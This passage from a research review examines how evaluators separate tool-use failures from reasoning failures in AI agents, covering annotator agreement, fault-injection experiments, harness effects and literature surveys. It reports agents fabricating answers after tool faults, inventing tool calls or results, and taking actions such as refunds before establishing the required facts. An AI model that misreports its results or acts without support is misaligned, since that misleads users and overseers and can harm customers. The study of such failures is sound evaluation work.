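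The scheme has no type for tool faults, so they have to be classified under other types. One web task was to find the current headmaster of a school. In a run on the live web, the school's website refused the agent's requests, and the agent ran out of steps. With saved copies of the same pages, it found the right name. Under the scheme's definitions, the live run would count as a step-limit failure. On a question about China's richest person, the search service returned an outdated text, and the agent repeated the name in it. A reader of the record would see valid calls followed by a wrong answer, and might well choose "reasoning deficit". Zhu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

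Grading errors can also look like poor reasoning. In an example from Shi, Gao and colleagues, a user asked for the credit line of a museum's painting and the full name of the artist's mother. The agent found both, but the grader also required the answer to name Rembrandt as the artist, and it didn't. They label this reasoning/other because the agent failed to state a fact it had retrieved. Since the user hadn't asked who the artist was, an auditor might reasonably call this a grading error instead.

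### How far human readers agree

A natural test of a scheme is to have two people label the same runs without consulting each other. The share of runs on which they agree is hard to interpret, because some agreement happens by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each person had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

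In Agent A's model report, two labellers agreed on 61 of 70 failures, or 87%. If one assigned 50 of the failures to tool use and the other 51, they would agree on about 60% by chance, and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.68. The correction is larger for rare labels. If two people each apply a label to 10 of 200 runs, and only four of those runs are the same, they agree on 94% of the runs, but κ is only 0.37.

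*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger recent tests, which examined failures of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, with two harnesses for each model. Two experienced annotators independently labelled 200 trajectories using 12 failure types. Their agreement, measured by pooled κ, was 0.66, but κ was below 0.5 for six of the types. The researchers sensibly combine those six as "others" in their main chart.

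People find it much easier to agree on whether a run succeeded than on why it failed. When Zhu and colleagues checked 300 runs, two annotators reached a κ of 0.97 on success, and the default judge model reached 0.95 against the final human labels. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the study's failure types. The two studies used different runs, so the gap between 0.97 for success and 0.66 for causes is only a rough guide to how much harder causes are to label.

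Shi, Lin and colleagues then used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge for 6,028 trajectories from 45 benchmarks. Its κ against the human labels was 0.51. The large sample makes the share of each label more precise, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge tends to label a misread page as a wrong factual answer, that error will inflate the share of wrong factual answers however many trajectories it labels.

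The most common types were wrong factual answers, algorithmic bugs and changes that broke hidden tests. These labels describe the output well, and a reader can often check them against the answer or the test results. The researchers interpret them as a persistent gap in the models' understanding, knowledge and reasoning, which is plausible for hard tasks, but the labels alone don't establish it. They also found that Gemini often started with a correct hypothesis and then dropped it when it found conflicting information online. The search, the reading of the page or the decision to trust it could each have caused the wrong factual answer.

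Faulty tasks may also have caused some of the failures. In a later audit, the researchers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. One coding task had hidden tests that checked for exact log messages the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. If the sample included trajectories from such tasks, a label like "broke a hidden test" would be accurate but would mislead anyone trying to improve the agent.

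### Finding the decisive step automatically

Developers want to know where in a run a failure happened as well as what type it was. Who&When is a set of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which people have labeled the step at fault. *Diagnosing with Insights* tests three ways of finding that step with a language model. One gives the model the whole trajectory at once. Another goes through the trajectory step by step and asks the model at each point whether something has gone wrong.

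The third, AgentScope, is the study's own system. It turns the trajectory into a graph that records the purpose, action and result of each step, then runs a separate check for each of the ten failure types. For example, to find an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, a model compares the purpose stated in one step with the tool call in the next. Finally, a model chooses the candidate failure that best explains the bad outcome. The method is thorough but slow, and one trajectory of 120 steps took 242 model calls and about 12 minutes.

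The researchers built AgentErrata to label both the type of failure and the step where it occurred, because Who&When lacks the type and MAST, another well-known dataset, lacks the step. They inserted a failure of a chosen type into successful runs, either by replaying the run with the failure in place or by editing the record afterwards, and kept the runs in which it made the task fail. They checked all 303 resulting trajectories by hand.

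With this method, the researchers know the cause of each failure because they introduced it. But the failures are artificial and spread roughly evenly over the ten types, so the dataset can't show how often agents fail in each way.

The table shows how often each method found the exact step when the model didn't have the task's solution. Who&When has two parts, with 126 runs from automatically generated agent systems and 58 from hand-built ones.

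| Method | Model | Who&When, generated | Who&When, hand-built | AgentErrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | GPT-5.1 | 21.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Step by step | GPT-5.1 | 25.4% | 24.1% | 1.3% |
| AgentScope | GPT-5.1 | 25.4% | 22.4% | 31.4% |
| Step by step | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.1% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| AgentScope | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 25.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best result in the table is below 40%. AgentScope has a clear advantage only on AgentErrata, where the inserted failures come from the same list of types as AgentScope's checks. On the hand-built runs with GPT-5.1, the step-by-step method led by one trajectory, 14 to 13. If answers within three steps of the right one count as correct, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 succeeds on 54.1% of AgentErrata.

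Part of the inaccuracy comes from different labelling rules. According to *Diagnosing with Insights*, the Who&When annotators generally marked the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the mistake with the greatest effect on the outcome. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as a failed check or the submission of the answer. In the refund run, the first-mistake rule would mark the step where the agent swapped the times, and AgentScope's rule could mark the refund on C1. Both answers would help a developer, but exact-match scoring would count one of them as wrong. Barke and colleagues' rule would skip a first mistake that the agent corrected, so it could give a third answer.

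Identifying the type was also difficult. AgentScope with GPT-5.1 named the correct type, out of ten, in 45.9% of the AgentErrata runs, compared with 18.2% for a model that read the whole trajectory with the list of types in its instructions. The scoring is fairly lenient because it gives credit if any of the predicted types is correct. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.1 was often no better than the older GPT-4o. *ToolRobustBench*'s scorer did much better at naming the primary error in short records of tool calls, so long trajectories are probably a large part of the problem.

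### Using the shares

These accuracies are high enough to help a person find the runs worth reading, but too low for a fully automatic count of causes, especially one with many narrow categories. An evaluator can also merge failure types that readers confuse, and publish the agreement between readers on each remaining type next to that type's share of failures.

*SING* applied the same rule and the same kind of judge to both search methods, so many labelling errors should affect both totals similarly. The 12.9% of labels for invalid calls in GPT-5-mini's results can't be compared in this way with the 95.4% of failed runs in *STAGE-Claw*. The two figures have different denominators, and the first leaves out wrong values in valid calls, while the second includes writes that the agent never reached.

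Labels are more reliable for problems a reader can see in the record, such as a malformed call, a missing calendar entry or a search that returned no suitable tool, than for why those problems happened or whether the task would have succeeded without them. To find out either, an evaluator has to change the suspected cause and run the task again.

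## Experiments that change the tools, the harness or the evidence

An experiment keeps the model and the task the same and changes only the suspected cause of failure. If the completion rate changes by more than chance would explain, the evaluator knows that the suspected cause made the difference. A record of a run can't establish this because it doesn't show what would have happened without that cause. For example, an agent that swapped the times of two charges and refunded the wrong one might have made the same refund even if it had read the times correctly. Buchanan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they extended Terminal-Bench's time limit.

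The main complication is that agents vary between runs even when nothing has changed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs of the same task by the same model, with all tools working, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Experiments therefore compare averages over many runs, which don't show which failures the tested change would have prevented. *AgentCheck* removes some of the variation by recording the tool results from one run and replaying them in a second, with a fault added to one result. The replay continues until the agent's calls diverge from the recording.

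### One wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the effect of a single tool-use mistake. After the agent writes its first tool call but before the call runs, the software replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request. Because the agent has already decided what to ask for, any extra failures must start with the altered call.

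A program checked the calls, the final state and the values in each answer. Over 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the substitution to 74.5% with it (95% confidence interval for the increase: 18.4 to 25.5 points). Of the 516 tasks that agents completed correctly without the substitution, 286 went wrong with it. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, although it could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city or patient. This is good support for treating tool use as a separate source of failure, since one wrong value in a call was often enough to fail a task without any mistake in the plan.

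The measured increase also depended on the grader. Three language models judging the same runs put it at only 2.5 points, because they compared each answer with a task description, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that didn't contain the right temperature. Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared almost unaffected, with an increase of 0.6 points, but it ran no tool in 165 of the 175 runs meant to be altered, so those runs had no call to alter. The models tested are old, and newer ones may recover more often.

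### The tool-use tax

Merely offering tools can also make a model perform worse. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on problems that they could attempt with or without tools. For school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, the agent had a calculator. For questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, it could also search, read and compare. Most versions of the problems included added distractors, such as facts about a similar person.

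Each model attempted the same problems under four main conditions:

- It reasons step by step, without tools.
- It follows a prompt in the function-calling format, still without tools.
- It can call tools, but they return nothing useful.
- It can call working tools.

Each condition adds one thing to the one before, so the differences add up to the whole effect of giving the model tools:

accuracy with tools − accuracy by reasoning = format effect + protocol effect + effect of real results

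On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy under the four conditions was 85.4%, 84.8%, 30.6% and 52.1%. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Format | Protocol | Real results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
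| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling protocol the "tool-use tax". On GSM8K, this loss was larger than the benefit of real calculator results for all three models, so each did better without a calculator.

The protocol effect probably overstates that tax. A calculator that returns nothing is broken, and some of the drop must come from agents that waited for a result or were misled by its absence. Repairing the calculator reverses that part of the drop, so the benefit of real results is overstated by the same amount. It is safer to compare the format-only condition directly with working tools. On GSM8K, scores with working tools are lower by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B.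 Most of Qwen3-32B's loss therefore comes from the prompt format.

Distractors don't explain the loss either, although the study presents it as a problem of noisy inputs. On the original mathematics problems, the models scored higher with reasoning alone than with working tools, by 39.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.4 for Qwen3-32B and 17.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. These gaps are slightly larger than when the versions with distractors are included.

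Removing the distractors from the agent's evidence left Qwen3-4B's accuracy with tools almost unchanged at 52.5%, but a calculator that always returned the problem's final answer raised it to 89.2%. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2% with that calculator, compared with 90.7% by reasoning alone. In some runs, GPT-4.1-mini must have failed to ask for the answer or to use it, and both count as tool-use failures here.

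### Tool gains within reach of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of the benefit of tools was redundant. They took the problems that a model solved with working tools but not with tools that returned nothing, and counted how many it also solved by reasoning alone.

| Dataset and model | Problems where working tools helped | Share also solved by reasoning | Share of all problems solved by reasoning |
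|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 673 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 669 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 332 | 88.0% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 58 | 67.2% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 56.1% | 87.1% |

The last column gives a baseline for the overlap. A model that solves 91% of all GSM8K problems by reasoning can be expected to solve most of those where a calculator helped. The two larger models' HotpotQA results are more interesting because tools helped mainly on questions that were harder than average for reasoning alone, though there were fewer than 60 such questions for each model.

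A bad plan in a run's record is weak evidence that the model couldn't have planned the task. The researchers labelled 195 of Qwen3-4B's failed GSM8K runs as having a coherent but incorrect plan, despite adequate evidence and a working calculator. The same model had solved 80.5% of those problems by reasoning alone, nearly as high as its rate for all problems. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 73% of 63 runs. A stronger model may therefore not be the right remedy for failures that look like poor reasoning.

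These results apply to tasks where tools are optional, such as a sum the agent can work out without a calculator, and not to tasks that require a tool, such as refunding a charge through the payment service.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

SafeActBench, the source of the refund example, uses tasks that do need tools. Lin and colleagues wrote 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, the agent must investigate, then either take one or more actions or correctly do nothing.

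The central rule is that an agent must establish every required fact before it acts. If R(a) is the set of facts that action a requires, then

a is supported ⇔ every fact in R(a) is established before a

A program records where each fact came from, so reading $49.99 on charge C1 doesn't establish the amount of C2, even though the amounts match. The agent also has to use the right tool and arguments, and a run that breaks any requirement fails. People reviewed 300 of the program's verdicts on whether an action was supported and disagreed with five.

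Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in a harness associated with its developer and in a shared harness built with Inspect. They ran every case three times. In the table, "Acted too early" is the share of runs in which the agent attempted an action before finishing the required investigation, out of all runs with an attempted action. The last column covers only runs in which the agent finished the investigation before acting.

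| Model | Harness | Judging an action | Single actions | Acted too early | Success after full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Inspect | 96.5% | 54.2% | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspect | 94.2% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
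| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Inspect | 83.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Inspect | 94.2% | 60.3% | 37.0% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Inspect | 77.9% | 31.3% | 46.3% | 93.2% |

In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly but completed only 60.3% of single-action tasks. The two figures come from different cases, so the researchers also tested three other configurations on the same 100 single-action cases, both as judgment tasks and as tasks to complete. The agents judged 95% to 99% of the proposed actions correctly when given all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks when they had to investigate and act themselves. Every proposed action in that comparison was valid, so an agent could have scored well by approving everything, but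 the agents rejected all 24 invalid actions in a separate check.

Most of the gap disappeared in a further experiment, in which agents had to find the evidence but received a proposed action to approve, block or defer. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code decided correctly in 94.9% of these cases, compared with 100% when it also received the evidence. The experiment scored only the decision, so the much larger gap on the full tasks seems to come mainly from having to construct the action and complete every required lookup first.

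The last column of the table supports separating failures to gather information from failures to act on it. Once an agent had gathered what it needed, it usually chose the right tool, target and arguments, at a rate above 93% in nine of ten configurations. These runs may have been easier than the others, since they include only those in which the agent investigated fully, but few of them could have failed because of a badly written call. Failures were harder to separate in tasks with several actions, where agents left requirements unresolved, stopped partway through, or did both in the same run.

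### The same model in two harnesses

Changing the harness could raise or lower a model's score. On the 570 tasks that involve investigation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in Inspect (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 7.9), while GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower in its own (2.5 to 11.2). The other three models scored 2.8 to 4.7 points higher in their own harnesses, but the confidence intervals for those differences include or reach zero.

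A model can fail at similar rates in two harnesses but in different ways. On single actions, GLM-5.2 failed about 68% of runs in either harness. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of all runs and almost never failed to act. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% of all runs and took no action in 37%. An evaluator might describe the model as reckless after seeing only the ZCode results, or as hesitant after seeing only the Inspect results.

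The set of completed cases also differed between harnesses. If a case counts as completed when at least two of three runs succeed, Qwen3.8-Flash completed 75 cases only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, but it is a reason not to attribute a particular failure to the model alone.

### Is stopping an investigation early a tool-use failure?

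An agent that refunds C2 without reading its record has omitted a needed call, which is a tool-use failure under the definition used here. But the agent may have skipped the call because it wrongly decided that it knew enough, which would be a reasoning failure.

The share of failures attributed to tool use can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator labels them. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code acted too early in about 38% of single-action runs, took no action in about 2%, and never failed after a full investigation. Tool use would account for about 96% of these failures if the evaluator counted omitted calls as tool-use failures, but almost none if early actions were counted as bad decisions.

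Agents also stopped early when the right outcome was to do nothing. In those cases, between 22% and 63% of runs ended without the agent attempting an action or doing the investigation that would have justified inaction. These runs did no harm, so evaluators shouldn't count them as unsafe.

The experiments support both labels. Agents judged actions well when they had complete evidence, which suggests that gathering it was the weak point, but deciding when to stop gathering is also a judgement. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct early stopping with a small classifier that can require another tool step when an agent is about to finish. On unseen GSM8K problems, the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a reflection step raised it to 74.9%. The best version recovered only about 5% of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, so stopping early was probably a smaller part of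 that model's problem.

Some failures can be classified by what the agent wrote before the call, but many agents will have written nothing about why they stopped investigating. It would be better to give incomplete investigation its own row in a report than to force every case into one category.

### Withholding a record

Lin and colleagues also changed the evidence, using 43 single-action cases and three of the configurations. When they made one decisive record unavailable, agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often. The agents still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 runs, although nothing they could find justified it. When the researchers instead changed a record to contradict the action, which they could do in 22 cases, agents acted 55 to 70 percentage points less often.

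Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied it, so agents rarely acted because they had failed to check. They may have taken the missing record as permission, which would be a misread result, or recognized that it was missing and acted anyway, which would be a reasoning failure.

To separate searching from deciding, the researchers gave agents the relevant tool responses directly, with the decisive record still missing. Qwen3.8-Flash then acted in 13 of 43 cases, down from 23. The drops for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (23 to 18) and GLM-5.2 (20 to 14) could be due to chance. Poor searching can't explain the 13 to 18 cases per model in which agents still acted, because they already had the relevant responses.

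Surprisingly, agents acted less often, in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the fact that the record was missing. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

### Injecting tool faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* inserted one fault into each of many conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard. A tool could time out, disappear, reject a renamed argument, or return a wrong value in the right format. Six models made 1,920 runs, including some without faults. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so they actually caught wrong values far less than 58.8% of the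 time. Telling the agents to check every result made no measurable difference.

A run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as the same model's run without a fault. A missing tool lowered the recovery rate from 63.3% to 39.9%, while the other faults left it at 59% to 60%, within normal variation. This measure misses cases where an agent leaves every record correct but tells the customer a wrong balance.

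Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked the final answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 6% to 26% of the time. One agent added up the rows returned from a truncated file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

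The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs when results had missing data, and in 15.3% when permission was refused. The first figure is probably too low, because the missing-data fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

To test whether the content of the result was the cause, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned.

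| Result returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a clear refusal cut fabrication by more than half. The share of honest failures barely changed, so correct answers rose by about as much as fabrication fell. Every task had another route to the answer, and agents were more likely to find it when they knew the usual one had failed.

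In all these runs the fault began in the tool, and a truncated result may give the agent no reason to suspect a problem. But if the agent could have checked the number of rows, the failure is partly its own. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that after the same injected fault, one agent's later calls may reveal the true state in time to correct the error, while another's reveal it too late or never. A recovery rate therefore depends on what an agent happened to see as well as how well it responded, and an evaluator should record both.

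### The same error in a different place

Whether a model retries a failed call depends partly on how the harness presents the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared in the usual tool message, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and put its error in a note from the software, the same five almost always responded correctly.

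Replacing the failed call with a note and advice had a serious side effect when no retry could fix the error. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in only 2% of these cases, compared with 95% when the harness left the conversation alone and 100% when the harness kept the failed call and put the same text in a new user message.

Woo and colleagues built the last version into model-serving software. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool faults, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Correcting one decision may not be enough to change the final state of a long conversation.

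The same model often makes the right decision when the harness puts the same error text in a different place, so a failure to retry has no simple interpretation. A labeller could reasonably call it a reasoning failure, since the agent read the error and made a poor decision, but a developer can often fix it by changing the harness without changing the model.

### Does stronger reasoning cause invented tool calls?

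Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training a model to reason better can increase its tool errors, so tool use and reasoning are not independent. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tools or only an unsuitable one. In both cases, the model should say that it can't help. The table shows how often it instead invented a tool or a result, or misused the unsuitable tool.

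| Comparison | No tools offered | Unsuitable tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, standard → thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after training to call tools directly | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
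| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after training to reason, then call tools | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100.0% |

The last two rows come from the most controlled experiment. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B were trained on the same tasks with the same rewards, and differed only in whether the model had to reason before calling a tool. Training only on mathematics, without tools, also increased invented calls. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is the factor most closely associated with the increase.

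The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies greatly. For Qwen3-8B with no tools offered, turning thinking on added about four bad responses in 296. The model trained to reason first also learned its task better, earning a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so the amount of learning may explain part of its increase in invented calls. Its training tasks always came with suitable tools, so it had no practice in declining. The same model improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, so a test of correct calls alone would have shown progress while invented calls rose sharply.

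In a later experiment, Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, and fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs with faults while correct answers stayed at about 46%. Reasoning apparently gave the agents a chance to notice that a result was incomplete. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, another later study, compared three reasoning models with standard versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered no better. These results can all be right, because one study removed reasoning from a working agent while the others mostly compared models with different training or settings. In all of them, changing how a model reasons changed its tool errors, so the two kinds of failure can share a cause.

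The harness can produce invented results too. Gurram found agents reporting tool results without having run any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In nearly all the commercial models' runs where no tool ran, this was because the model wrote a call and a final answer in one reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in that harness and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface. An evaluator who finds invented results should therefore check how the harness handles replies that contain both a call and an answer before blaming the model's reasoning.

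## Surveys of the literature and of practitioners

Experiments can separate some tool-use failures from reasoning failures. Literature reviews count what papers measure, which partly shows how many evaluators try to make this separation, and surveys of practitioners add what companies do without publishing it. The counts depend heavily on which measures the researchers group together. For example, one taxonomy classifies calling the right tools in the wrong order as a planning problem rather than a tool-use problem.

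### Four objectives of evaluation

Mohammadi and colleagues at the software company SAP organise agent evaluation by what to evaluate and how to evaluate it. The "how" covers practical choices such as the test data, the environment and the scoring method. The "what" consists of four objectives.

| Objective | What it covers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Task completion, quality of the output, speed and cost | Success rate, response time |
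| Capabilities | Tool use, planning and reasoning, memory, collaboration between agents | Tool selection accuracy, recall of facts from earlier in a conversation |
| Reliability | Consistency across runs, robustness to changes and errors | pass^k, success rate after a change to the input |
| Safety and alignment | Fairness, harm, compliance and privacy | Share of harmful responses, resistance to malicious instructions |

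Behaviour is the agent's performance as a user sees it, treating the agent as a black box. Capabilities concern how the agent gets its results. Task completion therefore falls under the behaviour objective and tool use under capabilities, which supports reporting them separately. Mohammadi and colleagues call completion a predominant and essential measure, but acknowledge the criticism that it gives limited insight into failures, especially on benchmarks where most models rarely succeed.

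The survey's table of metrics lists task completion rate as a measure of tool use, next to tool selection accuracy. The two are nearly the same for a task that takes a single call, but they can differ widely for longer tasks. Agents A and B both completed 63.2% of their scored runs, although A had 50 tool-use failures and B had 15.

The text describes pass@k as a common measure of consistency, but the table lists it under task completion. The table's classification makes more sense, because an agent that succeeds in only one of ten runs is inconsistent but still has an estimated pass@10 of 1.

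Mohammadi and colleagues limit "tool use" to a single call, including the decision whether to make one, and treat the choice and order of several tools as planning. This difference matters more for counting failures than the previous one. The table below applies their taxonomy to four mistakes in the refund task.

| Mistake | Likely place in the taxonomy | Source of failure as defined here |
|---|---|---|
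| The agent carelessly enters C1 instead of C2 | Capabilities: tool use | Tool use |
| The agent refunds C2 without reading its record | Capabilities: probably planning, since the task takes several calls | Tool use (an omitted call) |
| The agent swaps the times of the two charges | Unclear, perhaps reasoning | Tool use (a misread result) |
| The agent repeats a refund after a timeout, without checking | Reliability: robustness | Tool fault, with a mistake by the agent |

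Only the first mistake clearly counts as a tool-use failure in the taxonomy. An evaluator who follows the taxonomy will therefore probably report fewer tool-use failures than one who follows this report's definition, even from the same runs.

Measures of reasoning can also depend on tool calls. Mohammadi and colleagues describe T-Eval, a benchmark that scores reasoning by how closely the agent's next call matches the expected one at each step. An agent that reasons correctly but names the wrong tool would presumably lose points for reasoning. Comparing a "reasoning score" with a "tool-use score" is therefore risky without checking how the evaluator calculated each. A statement such as "the agent chose the right tool for 82% of requests" avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the evaluator classifies abilities.

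### One hundred papers on security agents

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers, published between January 2023 and March 2026, on agents that do security work such as finding vulnerabilities, simulating attacks and repairing code. It also divides the same measures into four groups, but these only partly match the four objectives.

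| Measure | Mohammadi and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Behaviour | Task effectiveness |
| Response time | Behaviour | Task effectiveness |
| Cost | Behaviour | Process |
| Choice of tool | Capabilities | Process |
| Consistency across runs | Reliability | Safety and reliability |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Safety and alignment | Safety and reliability |
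| Comparison with people or other software | No separate objective | Comparison with baselines |

Both schemes separate the outcome from how the agent reached it, but a capability is a property of the agent, whereas a process measure describes what happened in a run. Process measures are a safer basis for counting failures because a trajectory can show that an agent made a wrong tool call without showing that it could not make the right one.

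Nie and colleagues then counted the papers in each group that had no measure. They checked the full text of each of these papers, so the counts should be fairly reliable.

| Group | Papers with no measure | Most common measure | Papers with that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task effectiveness | 6 | Success or completion | 51 |
| Process | 29 | Cost or number of tokens | 32 |
| Safety and reliability | 70 | Consistency | 18 |
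| Comparison with baselines | 4 | Comparison with non-AI tools | 36 |

Seventy-one papers have a process measure, though reporting what its runs cost is enough for a paper to qualify. Another common measure is the number of steps an agent took, which 21 papers report. Only one paper counts as reporting the accuracy of tool calls.

That paper is CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications that Zhu, Jin and colleagues repaired. Even this entry may be generous, because Nie and colleagues describe the benchmark as emphasising the need to assess agents that attack concrete targets, but don't describe a score for individual calls. They find the rarity of the measure notable, given that developers advertise many of these agents as tool users. They think it would help to distinguish reasoning failures from execution failures, such as choosing an irrelevant scanner or issuing a malformed command.

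A paper can report something useful about tool use without having a metric for it. AutoPT, another paper in the review, tested agents on attacks against websites and found that they knew the general procedure well but often failed to write commands that worked against real targets. This finding is close to the distinction between reasoning and tool use, and a developer could act on it, but a count of metrics doesn't include it.

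The 1% figure therefore understates how much researchers know about tool use. It also can't be generalized to all agent research, because the review covers only peer-reviewed papers in one field. Still, the review shows that these papers often report how many tasks an agent completed but very rarely how many of its calls were right.

### The Stanford-led review

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a wider range of agents over an earlier period. The team, led by researchers at Stanford University, screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84. For each paper, they recorded which of four kinds of metric it included.

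| Kind of metric | All papers | Academic papers | Industry papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | 96% | 87% |
| Safety and governance | 53% | – | – |
| Human-centred | 30% | 34% | 57% |
| Economic | 30% | 14% | 39% |

Technical metrics include accuracy and speed, human-centred metrics include trust and ease of use, and economic metrics include cost savings. Only 5% of the papers followed an agent over time.

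The columns are inconsistent. If every paper is either academic or from industry, the figure for all papers must lie between the figures for the two groups. But the overall figure of 83% is below both 96% and 87%, and the overall 30% for human-centred metrics is below both 34% and 57%.

The reported overlap between the two kinds of metric, 15% of all papers, is also too small to fit the review's other figures. If 96% of academic papers have technical metrics and 34% have human-centred ones, at least 30% must have both (96 + 34 − 100). For industry papers, the minimum is 44%.

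Different denominators might explain this. An appendix distinguishes percentages of all examined papers from percentages of those that qualified. The text gives the 83% as a share of the qualified papers but doesn't specify the denominator for the academic and industry figures. Technical metrics are the most common kind in every column, so that finding probably holds, but the comparison between academic and industry papers is much less certain.

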